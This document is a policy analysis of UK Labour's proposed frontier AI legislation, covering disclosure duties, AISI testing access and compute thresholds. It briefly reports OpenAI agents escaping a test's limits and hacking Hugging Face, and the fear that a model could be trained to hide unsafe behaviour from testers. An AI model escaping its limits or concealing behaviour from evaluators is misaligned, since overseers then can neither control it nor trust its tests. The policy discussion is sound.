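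Even with access to a finished model, AISI might have only a few weeks to test it, while the company had been testing earlier versions for months. Only the company's records would show when a dangerous ability first appeared, or whether an alarming result vanished after a change to the training. AISI would also waste time repeating tests if it did not know which ones the company had already run.

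The Bletchley agreement covered joint testing but did not promise the companies' own test results. The statutory code in Kyle's February statement would require those results, but it did not include access to the models. Computing described the proposals as going "significantly further" than the voluntary agreement, which is true of disclosure. But a law that required only disclosure would have left AISI relying on the companies' goodwill for access to the models.

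Whether Labour meant to require access therefore depends on what it meant by "independent oversight". Tests by AISI or auditors would have required companies to let them use the model, while a review of the companies' own tests might not have. Voluntary access had produced some results by May 2024, when AISI's *Fourth progress report* described "real engagement" from leading companies and said the institute had tested one frontier model before its release. The report did not name the model or say what access AISI had received.

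### One model from plan to release

Suppose Labour's proposals of November and February are all law, and a company in Britain decides in January to train a large new model called Heron.

1. In January, the company forecasts that Heron will cross the capability threshold. It has to report this to the government before training starts. The government can ask questions and begin to prepare, but the company does not need its permission.
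2. Training runs from March to June. The company has to protect Heron's weights, which grow more valuable as training goes on. Its engineers test unfinished versions along the way, and "all of the test data" ought to include what they find. Labour did not say whether the company would hand this over during training or at the end.
3. In July, the company tests the finished model for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyber attacks or biological weapons. An independent body oversees the tests, and may or may not use Heron itself. The company tells the government what it is testing for. If it has left out biological weapons, officials can at least see the gap.
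4. In August, the tests show that Heron can give a beginner useful help in growing a dangerous pathogen if the user gets past its safeguards. The company has to disclose this. It then decides for itself whether to fix the problem, delay the launch or go ahead.
5. Heron goes on sale in September. The company still has to keep the weights secure, unless it has chosen to publish them and the law allows that. The Bletchley agreement covered testing after release as well as before it, but Labour's reported duties did not say whether companies had to keep testing.

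If the company gave Heron two more months of training in November and it became much better at writing software, it is unclear whether it would count as a new model needing a new notice or as an improved version of the old one. If the company never sold Heron but used it to speed up its own research, the notice duty would still apply because it depends on training, and so would the security duty. The testing duty probably would too, because Labour did not tie it to release. This is an advantage over rules that apply only once a product reaches the market.

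In August, the most important moment in the example, officials would know that Heron was dangerous before the public could use it, which the Bletchley agreement did not guarantee. But nothing in Labour's published proposals would have let them stop the launch. They could have warned the company, briefed the security services or gone to the press. A duty to disclose mainly puts pressure on companies that care about their reputation or their relations with government.

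### The London Tech Week speech

*Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety* (Davies, 2024) reports what Kyle told founders, executives and investors at London Tech Week during the election campaign. Most of the article is about growth: ten-year research budgets, a National Data Library, and faster planning decisions for data centres. On frontier AI, Kyle said a Labour government "would legislate to require the frontier AI labs to release their safety data". The aim was to "legislate the standards that are already in the voluntary code". He said Labour wanted to make sure companies kept to that code, rather than disrupt it, and to let new entrants know that they would have to meet the same legal requirements. He also promised to keep AISI and give it a statutory footing.

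| | February 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What companies hand over | "All of the test data" | "Their safety data" |
| What they are testing for | Companies must say | No mention |
| Notice of training | In press reports of the plan | No mention |
| Independent oversight | In press reports of the plan | No mention |
| Place of the voluntary agreement | A statutory code replaces it | The law fixes standards already in it |
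| AISI | Helps reassure the public through independent scrutiny | Stays, with a statutory footing |

The June version required less of companies. It kept compulsory disclosure but dropped the word "all" and the duty to explain the tests, and it did not mention notice before training or independent oversight. "Safety data" is also a looser term than "test data". It could include reports of accidents and misuse as well as test results, or it could cover only the findings that a company decided were about safety. If a test showed that a model had become unexpectedly good at chemistry, for example, a company might classify that as a measure of performance.

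The duties left out of the speech were not necessarily withdrawn, since a politician talking to investors about growth has little reason to list every one. *UK Labour government would legislate for AI rules, lawmaker says* (Krupa, 2024) gave a similarly short account, in which Labour would keep AISI and move from voluntary codes to legislation. But the emphasis had clearly changed between November, when Labour presented its duties as something the government was failing to do, and June, when Kyle presented the law as a way to preserve what companies had already accepted.

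That description does not fit the Bletchley agreement very well. The agreement says developers are responsible for testing their models through "evaluations, transparency, and other appropriate measures", and the word "transparency" is the closest it comes to mentioning the release of safety data. A law that included only those standards would not have required companies to hand over anything specific.

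Kyle may also have been thinking of later promises. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, three weeks before his speech, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In the passages Belfield quotes, the companies promised to assess risks "as appropriate, before and during training" and to share details they could not publish with trusted bodies, including their home governments. If "the voluntary code" included Seoul, a duty to release safety data did build on something companies had agreed to. The June speech would also be less of a retreat, since the Seoul text covers the period before training. But Kyle did not mention Seoul in the reported remarks, so the link is a guess.

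The reports also differ over what Labour would put on a statutory footing. In Davies's account it was AISI. About a year later, PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* quoted Kyle as saying that there were "voluntary codes regulating AI" and that "we would put it on a statutory footing", where "it" seems to mean the codes. He may well have meant both. According to *The new UK government's stance on AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the government promised after the election to put AISI on a statutory footing, which supports Davies's account.

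A statutory footing would make AISI's future more secure but would not, by itself, give it any power over companies. The PoliticsHome article treats statutory footing and regulatory powers as separate steps and asks the government for both, but Kyle promised only the statutory footing.

Kyle's later statements support the narrow reading of the June speech. In December 2024, as technology secretary, he told parliamentarians that companies would not face stricter conditions on safety testing when the voluntary framework became law (Hersey, 2024, *UK’s AI safety code won’t be stricter when made law*). That is hard to reconcile with the November 2023 package, which contained duties that the Bletchley agreement lacked. It does not prove that Labour had already dropped those duties by June, because Kyle could have changed his mind in office. The LessWrong post, written soon after the election,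 had already pointed out that compulsory sharing of test results was missing from the new government's statements.

### What Labour left unspecified

Even the fuller version of February was far from a workable law. Andrew Griffith, the Conservative science minister, said that Labour did "not have a plan" for balancing safety with business growth. Tim Wright, a technology lawyer at the firm Fladgate, told Computing that the plans seemed "laudable at first blush" but needed much more work if they were not to discourage investment. Lawyers still had few other details to work from after the King's Speech. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* had to rely on Kyle's February interview to explain the content of the duties the new government intended.

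Four gaps would have made the most difference to companies:

- Labour did not name a regulator. AISI would receive or use the information, but it was not a regulator. If AISI became one, companies might be less open with it, because anything they shared could become evidence against them. If another body enforced the rules, it would need AISI's expertise.
- Labour gave no penalties for a company that failed to report a training run, skipped its tests or held back a bad result. A fixed fine could be small beside the cost of training a frontier model. Some laws set fines as a share of a company's worldwide revenue for this reason, and others make senior managers personally liable.
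- Labour did not propose a power to stop or delay a release. It did not rule one out either, and "independent oversight" could just about stretch to include it. But a power of that kind would have brought back much of Lucy Powell's licence, and Kyle would surely have had to defend it in public.
- Labour did not say how the government would keep the information confidential. Full test records could contain trade secrets and instructions for causing harm. *Emerging processes* suggests sending complete information to the government, some security details straight to the security agencies, and only general summaries to the public. AISI already published just a selection of its own results and kept its methods secret, so that nobody could use them to manipulate the tests. Kyle's promise that companies would "release" their data gave no hint of where he would draw these lines.

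## The argument for law over a voluntary agreement

Labour wanted a law even though the leading AI companies had already agreed to cooperate with government testing. Peter Kyle never made the whole case in one speech, but his statements between November 2023 and June 2024 add up to an argument with five premises:

1. Some frontier AI models could do grave harm.
2. The government cannot judge how dangerous a model is without seeing the results of tests on it.
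3. A company may stop keeping a voluntary promise once the promise becomes costly.
4. Companies that reach the frontier later never made the promise.
5. A law would solve these problems at an acceptable cost.

Kyle stated some of these reasons more openly than others. He named weapons and election interference as dangers in November 2023, and he made the point about new companies in June 2024. He said little about the existing companies breaking their word. He came closest at London Tech Week, where Davies reports that he promised to make sure the voluntary standards "are maintained". He also made a separate argument by comparing AI with social media.

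### How dangerous the models are

Conservative ministers agreed with Labour that frontier AI might do grave harm. The House of Lords was more sceptical. At a Communications and Digital Committee hearing on 6 February 2024 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024), Baroness Harding told Michelle Donelan that witnesses had urged the committee "time and again" to take nearer-term harms to society more seriously. If they were right, Labour was focusing on the wrong risks, because test reports from a handful of companies do little to prevent people from using ordinary models to commit fraud or spread disinformation.

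Donelan replied that nobody knew when the worst risks would appear, and that they might be two years or two months away because new models were coming. Labour could have given the same answer. Its premise requires a real possibility of grave harm, but not that this harm be the most urgent problem in AI.

In early 2024 the evidence for that possibility was mostly forecasts and small experiments, but it is now much stronger. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the limits of a test and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Chi Onwurah described the incident in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), and asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

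AISI published further evidence on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The test was easier in some ways because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. But until April 2026, no model had beaten even AISI's smaller and weaker test network.

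### What the government can learn without a law

The UK government conceded much of the second premise in its February 2024 response to its white paper consultation. It described its first challenge as "one of knowledge" and gave AISI the job of finding out what the most powerful systems could do.

Disclosing test results would be useful even if no number of good results can prove a model harmless, because a single bad one can reveal a danger. Sceptics could argue that tests prove less than Labour supposed, and the government itself doubted that any available technique could justify calling a system "safe", but the case for disclosure does not depend on certifying safety.

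Companies that disclose voluntarily can also withhold the information outsiders most want to see. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR, an independent testing group, internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI to do the research.

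The published report had redactions, and Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked for the full text. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), saying that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and saying that the refusal reinforced concerns about companies putting competition before public safety.

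This episode only partly supports Labour's premise. The redacted material concerned the pace of research rather than the dangers of a particular model, so a duty to hand over test results might not have covered it. Anthropic had also given METR access without any law requiring it. But the company alone decided how much MPs could see, and did so on commercial grounds.

### How the voluntary deal was struck

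The best argument for voluntary agreements is speed. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes how Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at Downing Street in May 2023 and persuaded each of them to let British officials test new models before release. The taskforce that would do the testing was a month old. No bill could have passed in that time, and few people in government yet knew enough to draft one.

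The companies had promised only "early or priority access", and in the rush nobody had settled what that meant. According to TIME, the government then asked for the models' weights. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, partly because other governments would have asked for the same. Officials dropped the request once they realised they could run their tests through a chat interface, and privately admitted that asking had been a mistake. This account is hard to reconcile with Matt Clifford's statement to MPs in November 2023 that the government had not asked for weights, unless he meant only the summit agreement.

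AISI and the companies also had to agree on how far the companies could monitor AISI's tests, which would run on the companies' own computers. Some researchers feared that a company that saw the tests could train a model to hide unsafe behaviour. The companies agreed not to log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves. A law could also have settled both points in AISI's favour, but negotiation probably did so sooner.

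Speed was a good reason to make a voluntary agreement in 2023, but it is a weaker reason to keep relying on one, since Parliament can legislate while the agreement continues.

### The record of access in 2024

Donelan told the Lords committee in February 2024 that AISI was already testing models. She would not say which, because some of the information was "highly commercially sensitive".

That spring, Politico reported that AISI had been unable to test some companies' models before release, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took up the reports in May. It said that such a failure would, "if true", undermine the institute's mission, and it asked the government to publish:

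- the models AISI had tested before release, with a summary of what it found
- any changes that developers made as a result, or declined to make
- the models AISI could not get, and the names and reasons of any companies that had refused

The committee considered that a refusal would break the agreement reported from Bletchley, although the published text of that agreement does not mention access. A refusal by OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would more clearly have broken their promise to Sunak at Downing Street. Computer Weekly asked the technology department whether AISI had tested every model the companies had agreed to provide, but received no response.

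AISI's own publications could not settle the matter. The results in its May 2024 progress report came from models that were already public. Later that year, TIME's *Jade Leung*, a profile of AISI's technology chief, reported that AISI had completed two pre-release tests, including one on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By January 2025, TIME had named three tested models, adding OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini Ultra.

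Anthropic and OpenAI both confirmed the tests in documents published with their launches. The only sources for the Gemini Ultra test are three unnamed people, two of whom said it found no significant new risks. Google released Gemini Ultra in February 2024, so if they were right, AISI had tested at least one important model early before Politico's report.

Ilott and Leung, AISI's director and chief technology officer, reported in *Our First Year* that the institute tested 16 models in its first year, some of them already public. Comparing the three known early tests with that total would not show how often companies refused, because neither the institute nor the companies published a list of the models AISI asked for. Nine companies took part in the Bletchley session, and the reports of early testing in 2024 identify only three of them.

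In November 2024 Kyle, by then technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that the voluntary agreement was "working, it's a good code". He also promised to make such agreements legally binding, according to the newspaper's report, which is reproduced in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*. The two statements are compatible. If companies already do what a law would require, the law will change little for them now, and it will keep the arrangement in place if they later change their minds. But Kyle's praise made the law look less urgent. It is also fairly weak evidence of the companies' conduct because, although Kyle had access to information that the public lacked, he was responsible for AISI and needed the companies' cooperation.

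His government then declined to give MPs the details they had requested. Its reply, which the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published on 10 January 2025 as *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, promised to put AISI on a statutory footing. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, ministers wrote that many details of the institute's work with developers were commercially sensitive. Donelan had given the same reason a year earlier, when Labour was arguing that people needed to know independent scrutiny was taking place.

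### The refusals of 2026

Cooperation seemed to be growing in 2026. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, reported in *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* that AISI had recently reached agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All four had given it access to frontier models before deployment.

On 9 September, Kelly (2026) wrote in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that AISI had played no part in the pre-release tests of Anthropic's new model. It was the first time AISI had been left out of such tests for an Anthropic model. Ruberry (2026) also reported, in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, that Anthropic had declined to submit the model. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, published on 25 September, Kelly (2026) cited reports that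 AISI would not get to test new models from either company.

Narayan announced on 12 October that the institute would keep its early access. Stan (2026) linked the interruption to a "White House hold" in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*.

These reports show that a leading company could leave AISI out of its testing and still release its model. They do not show that Anthropic did so to save money or time, as Labour's premise would predict. If the White House had asked the companies to hold back, the threat to the agreement came from another government. A British law might have strengthened AISI's position, or it might have left the companies with contradictory orders from London and Washington. British law is also generally difficult to enforce against foreign firms. It is unclear whether any such request explains the missing test of Mythos 5.1 or only those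 of the later models.

The government has since described the arrangement as intact. On 3 December 2026 the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said in a written answer, UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". He named no models and did not mention September, so his statement does not rule out exceptions. AISI's report on the OpenAI models, published two days earlier, is better evidence of cooperation, because the institute tested them with their safeguards off, which ordinary customers cannot do, and published an alarming result. The publication date does not show whether the tests came before release.

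The record supports a more modest premise than Labour's. Voluntary access has produced valuable tests for more than two years, but the companies can interrupt it whenever they or their own government choose.

### Companies that never made the promise

Kyle told London Tech Week that a law would let "any new entrants into the market" know they had a legal foundation to follow. This argument holds even if every existing company keeps its word, so it is consistent with his later praise for the code.

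The Conservative government had already accepted the main point. Its February 2024 response warned that voluntary measures would be "much harder" to govern if more firms began building highly capable systems, and acknowledged that commercial incentives might not always match the public good. If nine companies each spend a month on outside testing and a tenth, which has promised nothing, does not, the tenth can release its model a month sooner. The other nine then have a reason to shorten their own tests.

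Companies can choose whether to join a voluntary agreement, and one that expects to gain from being first has the least reason to do so. Ministers could still invite companies that had not joined, and voluntary agreements had already grown from nine companies at Bletchley to 16 at Seoul in about six months. Computer Weekly quotes Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led an international review of AI safety, as welcoming the Seoul commitments but saying they would need other regulatory measures alongside them.

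A law might also discourage the new companies it was meant to bind, because they would have to hire the safety researchers and lawyers that established companies already have. The government listed barriers to market entry among the questions it had yet to answer. A high threshold would remove most of this problem, because a company able to train a frontier model can afford to report its tests.

There is little evidence so far about how newcomers behave. All four companies in CEPA's account had been at Bletchley. This is consistent with voluntary agreements mainly constraining the companies that were there at the start, but the article does not claim to list every agreement.

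### Understanding the risks first

The Conservatives objected mainly to the timing. In their response of 6 February 2024, published two days after Kyle's BBC interview, they warned that binding measures introduced too soon could miss the real risks, quickly go out of date or stifle innovation. Donelan told the Lords committee that afternoon that she did not want to "bind our hands" with a law that was obsolete before it took effect.

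The government would consider legislating only if several conditions held:

- Existing safeguards were no longer adequate, and ministers had identified targeted measures that would reduce the risks.
- Ministers were not sufficiently confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively.
- Existing legal powers could not deal with the risks.
- Compulsion would significantly reduce the risks without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

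These conditions are sensible, but ministers could always say they had not yet been met. In May 2024 the Commons committee asked for firmer criteria, such as a model's performance or the computing power used to train it, and for a quarterly review before Parliament. The condition about confidence in voluntary measures is close to Labour's premise, and the refusals of September 2026 would have been relevant to it.

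The timing objection is strong against rules on how companies should make a model safe, because nobody in 2024 knew enough to write many of them. It is much weaker against a duty to disclose test results, since disclosure is one of the ways a government learns about the risks. But a disclosure law has to specify which companies and tests it covers, and those definitions can also become outdated.

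The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends keeping most thresholds, evaluation metrics and reporting formats out of the Act and letting a competent authority set them. The drawback is that MPs would vote for a law without knowing exactly what it would require.

Donelan also weakened her case by telling the Lords that some risks might be only months away. A government that waits for the risks to become clear before drafting a bill could be too late. This is a reason to prepare a law early, though it does not show that the first version would be good.

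### Kyle's question in the Commons

Kyle challenged Donelan about the response during a short session of questions to her department on 21 February 2024. He had one question and no follow-up, according to the transcript in Streetguide's *Topical Questions* (2024). He told MPs that, in its own white paper, the government foresaw a need for "mandatory reporting of frontier AI" in every jurisdiction, and asked why Donelan was leaving the job to a Labour government.

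According to Hansard, Donelan said she would take no lectures from the opposition on AI but did not challenge Kyle's description of her policy paper.

Kyle's description was partly wrong. The March 2023 white paper was not the source of the claim. The February 2024 response predicted that "some mandatory measures will ultimately be required across all jurisdictions", which is much broader than reporting. When discussing frontier developers, the government mentioned mandatory reporting as a measure countries such as the United States were "beginning to explore". Its own examples of possible duties were transparency about training data, risk management and corporate governance, and it left the choice open.

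Kyle also left out the word "ultimately". In the same passage, the government had written that acting before it understood the risks would do harm, and that it would take its time. Kyle was right that ministers eventually expected compulsory rules everywhere, but the two parties already agreed on that. They disagreed about timing, and he omitted what the government had said about it.

### Investment and goodwill

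Many people in government feared that regulation would drive AI companies away. Donelan told the Lords committee that OpenAI and Anthropic had chosen Britain for their international offices, which she presented as proof that Britain's approach was working. She also cited investments of £1 billion by Google and £2.5 billion by Microsoft. After the election, TIME wrote that Labour ministers had the same reason not to antagonise companies that could expand or shrink a local industry worth £5.8 billion in 2023.

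Companies choose where to open an office for many reasons, including staff, customers and universities, and Donelan offered no evidence that a duty to disclose test results would outweigh them. If the law applied to any frontier model on sale in Britain, moving the office would not help, because the company would face the same duty from Paris or San Francisco. It could avoid the duty only by keeping the model from British customers, so delayed or withheld products are probably a more realistic risk than closed offices.

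Losing the companies' goodwill is a more serious worry. TIME reports that officials strongly preferred keeping the companies friendly to risking the access AISI relied on. The Tony Blair Institute argues that AISI should not become a regulator, because it would lose its standing as a trusted technical body. Ilott and Leung were more hopeful about legislation, because they expected a statutory footing to give developers "long-term clarity" about working with AISI.

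Labour never published an estimate of what its law would cost. Compliance would probably cost little for companies that already test their models, which lends some support to the fifth premise, but the effects on investment and cooperation remain a matter of judgement.

### The comparison with social media

Kyle told the BBC in February 2024 that lawmakers had been "behind the curve" on social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI. Computing reported that he was referring to failures by legislators, regulators and the companies themselves. In both cases, the argument goes, a few large companies build a product that spreads quickly, know more than anyone else about its harms, and have competitive reasons not to dwell on them.

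Parliament was slow to regulate social media. It passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, 17 years after Facebook opened to the general public. Lawmakers also lacked research that the companies held privately. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked the company's unpublished research on how Instagram affected teenagers. A duty to share such research might have alerted lawmakers years earlier.

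But much of the harm from social media came from what millions of people did with it after launch, which no test of Facebook in 2006 would have predicted. Testers can ask a new AI model for help with a pathogen or set it to attack a practice network, so early disclosure should reveal more about AI than it would have about social media. It would reveal less about AI's slow effects on jobs, schools or politics, which are more like the effects of social media.

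The evidence was also different. Lawmakers had years of complaints about social media before they acted, whereas the gravest harms from AI were still predictions when Kyle spoke. Even so, the government had set up a testing institute within a year of ChatGPT's release.

The comparison with social media can also help the Conservatives. A detailed social media law from 2006 would have covered profile pages and friend lists, and would have needed rewriting for recommendation algorithms and short videos. Donelan told the Lords committee that ministers had "dramatically changed" the Online Safety Bill late in its passage. A simple duty on companies to disclose what they knew about harm would have needed far less revision. The history of social media so far supports Labour's proposal on test results more than it supports early regulation in general.

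## Which companies and models would be covered

Labour intended its law to cover a few leading AI developers, but it never named them. Between November 2023 and July 2024 it described them in three ways, each of which would have covered a slightly different set of organisations.

### From "small group" to "those working to develop"

As the Bletchley summit closed, Peter Kyle promised binding regulation of "the small group of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the same sentence, which the Morning Star printed in full, he listed the harms he feared, from misinformation to weapons. He was probably giving his reasons for regulation, though a strict reader could treat the list as a further condition that would exempt a powerful model with none of these dangers. The list would make a poor legal test, because much weaker models can also write misinformation.

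Chi Onwurah repeated the promise, without the list of harms, at the State of Open Conference in London in February 2024, according to The Stack's *Labour will wrap regulation around big tech*. She also praised open source software and said a Labour government would remove regulatory barriers to innovation. The phrase "small group" was partly a reassurance to her audience of software developers that the new rules would not apply to them.

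The manifesto, in the Labour Party's *Kickstart economic growth*, changed the "small group" to "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It gave no list or threshold, and the law firm Akin's *UK Labour Party's Manifesto Introduces Regulation of AI* (2024) noted that nobody had confirmed which companies Labour meant. The nine companies at Bletchley were the obvious candidates. The 16 that had signed the Seoul commitments a few weeks before the manifesto fit the word "handful" less well.

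The UK Government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024) dropped both the number and the word "companies", and referred instead to requirements on "those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". "Those" could include a university, a charity or a government laboratory. "Working to develop" also covers an organisation that has not yet finished such a model, such as a well-funded start-up training its first one. This fits both Kyle's argument about new entrants and a duty that begins before training.

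The King's Speech wording could even cover the cloud company that rents out the chips, though ministers gave no sign of wanting that. California's SB 1047 would have put duties on the operators of computing clusters as well as on developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

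None of Labour's three descriptions contains the word "general-purpose", which the Conservative government had used for its own possible rules. They could therefore cover a specialised model, such as one that designs proteins, which might be the most powerful of its kind and dangerous if misused. But Kyle's use of the term "frontier AI" suggests that he had only general-purpose systems in mind. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had addressed the risk from specialised models by setting a separate and much lower threshold for those trained mainly on biological sequences.

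### Why lawmakers count operations

A company about to start training could not tell whether its model would be among "the most powerful" without knowing what its rivals were secretly building. Labour's November 2023 proposal, a duty to report before training above a "capability threshold", implied a fixed level instead, but the company would still have to forecast an ability that nobody could yet measure. The EU AI Act's explanatory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, accepts that people may understand even a finished model's full range of abilities better once it is on the market.

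Suppose the threshold were the ability to give a beginner substantial help in growing a pathogen. Before training, the company has a design, data and a budget, but no model to test. It can test smaller models, but a skill missing from a small model may appear in a large one. If the company honestly forecast that its model would stay below the threshold and was wrong, a prosecutor would have to prove that it should have foreseen the result.

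Lawmakers use computing power, or compute, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, as a stand-in for how dangerous a model might be. A company has to estimate this number in advance to reserve enough chips, and officials can check the estimate against the number of chips and the length of the run. More compute has generally produced more capable models. The measure is rough, but a government can use it to decide which companies to question while there is still time to prepare.

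When Labour took office, the EU AI Act set a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and Biden's order, since revoked, set one of 10<sup>26</sup>.

The two thresholds also worked differently. In the American order, crossing the line triggered the reporting duty. The European test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has them. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a company can contest this presumption by showing that its model's actual capabilities do not present a systemic risk. Labour could have kept its capability threshold and used the same method to give companies a number to plan by.

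### A worked example

A standard rule of thumb estimates the compute in a training run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that it learns from. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more.

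Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024, six days after the King's Speech. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

That is almost four times the European threshold and less than two-fifths of the American one. A model of this size reaches the European threshold after training on about 4.1 trillion tokens, so Meta passed it roughly a quarter of the way through training. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold.

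Meta had taken part in the Bletchley session and was clearly one of the companies Labour had in mind. A British law using the European threshold would have required Meta to report its plans to train the largest model it had released, while one using the American threshold would not.

### The thresholds in 2026

Both numbers are still in use, although the American order is no longer in force. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act both use 10<sup>26</sup>. They also have a higher tier of duties for companies with large revenues, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* sets out.

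| Law | Training compute | Who has the heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Providers of models above the figure, unless they rebut the presumption, and of smaller models that the European Commission designates |
| California SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million; universities doing academic research are exempt |

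The revenue test protects universities and small firms, but it also puts a new company with billions in investment and few sales in the lighter tier. That would have conflicted with what Kyle wanted, which was for new entrants to face the same requirements as everyone else.

The choice of threshold greatly affects how many models are covered. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above the American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It put about fifteen more between the two thresholds, CSIS reports. On that count, the "handful" of companies covered by the American threshold would be just two, excluding Anthropic, Google and Meta. The real number is probably higher, because leading developers rarely publish their compute and Epoch has to estimate it. All three models came out in 2025, so a British law with the American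 threshold might have covered no released model at the time of the King's Speech.

A fixed threshold also covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the European threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The same could happen in Britain under the Tony Blair Institute's plan to leave thresholds out of the Act, if nobody used the power to update them.

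### Hard cases

All three of Labour's descriptions depend on who develops a model, so releasing Llama's weights for download would not have exempted Meta. Once a model is released this way, thousands of people have copies and the developer can no longer withdraw or fix it. A law aimed at the developer therefore has to impose its requirements before release.

Labour did not say whether open models would get lighter treatment, although Onwurah's support for open source might have led developers to expect it. The Tony Blair Institute argued in September 2024 that open release had so far done more good than harm and that any restriction would need strong evidence. It also warned that the balance could change as models became more capable and cheaper to train. Reporting and testing duties would not by themselves stop anyone publishing weights, so Labour could have applied both to open models without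 deciding whether to restrict their release.

Labour's wording does not mention where a company is based, which leaves unclear whether a Chinese developer with no UK office would be covered. Labour could hardly have exempted foreign developers, since most of the Bletchley companies were American and would do much or all of their training abroad. Parliament can legislate for conduct overseas, but must do so clearly, because courts normally presume that an Act applies only within the country. The usual solution is to require some link with Britain. The Online Safety Act, for example, covers foreign services with a significant number of British users. The EU AI Act similarly applies to models placed on the EU market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*.

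A market test works well for duties at the point of sale but less well for notice before training. A company in Hangzhou that is about to train a model has not yet offered it to anyone in Britain, and may not have decided whether it will. The law could require notice from any developer that intends to supply the British market, but the company could say that it decided to do so only after training.

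Enforcement is harder still. Britain could fine the company, but it might have no British assets to seize. A court could order internet providers to block the company's chatbot. If the company had published the model's weights, British firms could get the model from other websites or run it through an American cloud service, and the law would have to put duties on those firms instead.

A legal duty to share test results would also have been awkward for AISI, since the government had been unwilling to discuss security testing with China at Bletchley. Without an exemption, Chinese companies would have had to send their results to a British body that worked closely with the security services, which the Chinese government might well have forbidden.

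Many businesses fine-tune another company's model, meaning they train it further to improve it at tasks such as law or customer service. No one counts these businesses among the "handful" of companies to be regulated. But the American state laws include the computing used for fine-tuning in a model's total, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes for SB 53. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that later training could therefore push a model over the threshold even if the original run did not.

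If a firm started with a model trained using 9.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and added 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> of its own, the total would be just above 10<sup>26</sup>, though the firm would have done only about 3 per cent of the training. Ignoring the added training would be worse, because a company could then split one large run into several smaller ones and report none of them. SB 1047 tried to separate serious modification from routine adaptation with a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning costs. A British bill would have needed something similar, since "those working to develop" could describe either the original developer or the firm that changed its model.

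In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a further-trained version of its V3 model. By DeepSeek's figures, V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and the extra training for R1 added relatively little. That is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one, yet R1 came close to the best American models of the time on tests of mathematics and programming.

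American legislators have tried to write rules for small but powerful models and mostly given up. An early version of the RAISE Act covered models trained on a larger model's answers, a method called distillation, if the compute cost at least $5 million. The final version left this out. CSIS suggests legislators probably realised that developers might find other ways to make small models powerful. A Michigan bill would cover a model that cost more than $5 million, but only if its developer had spent over $100 million on models in the previous year.

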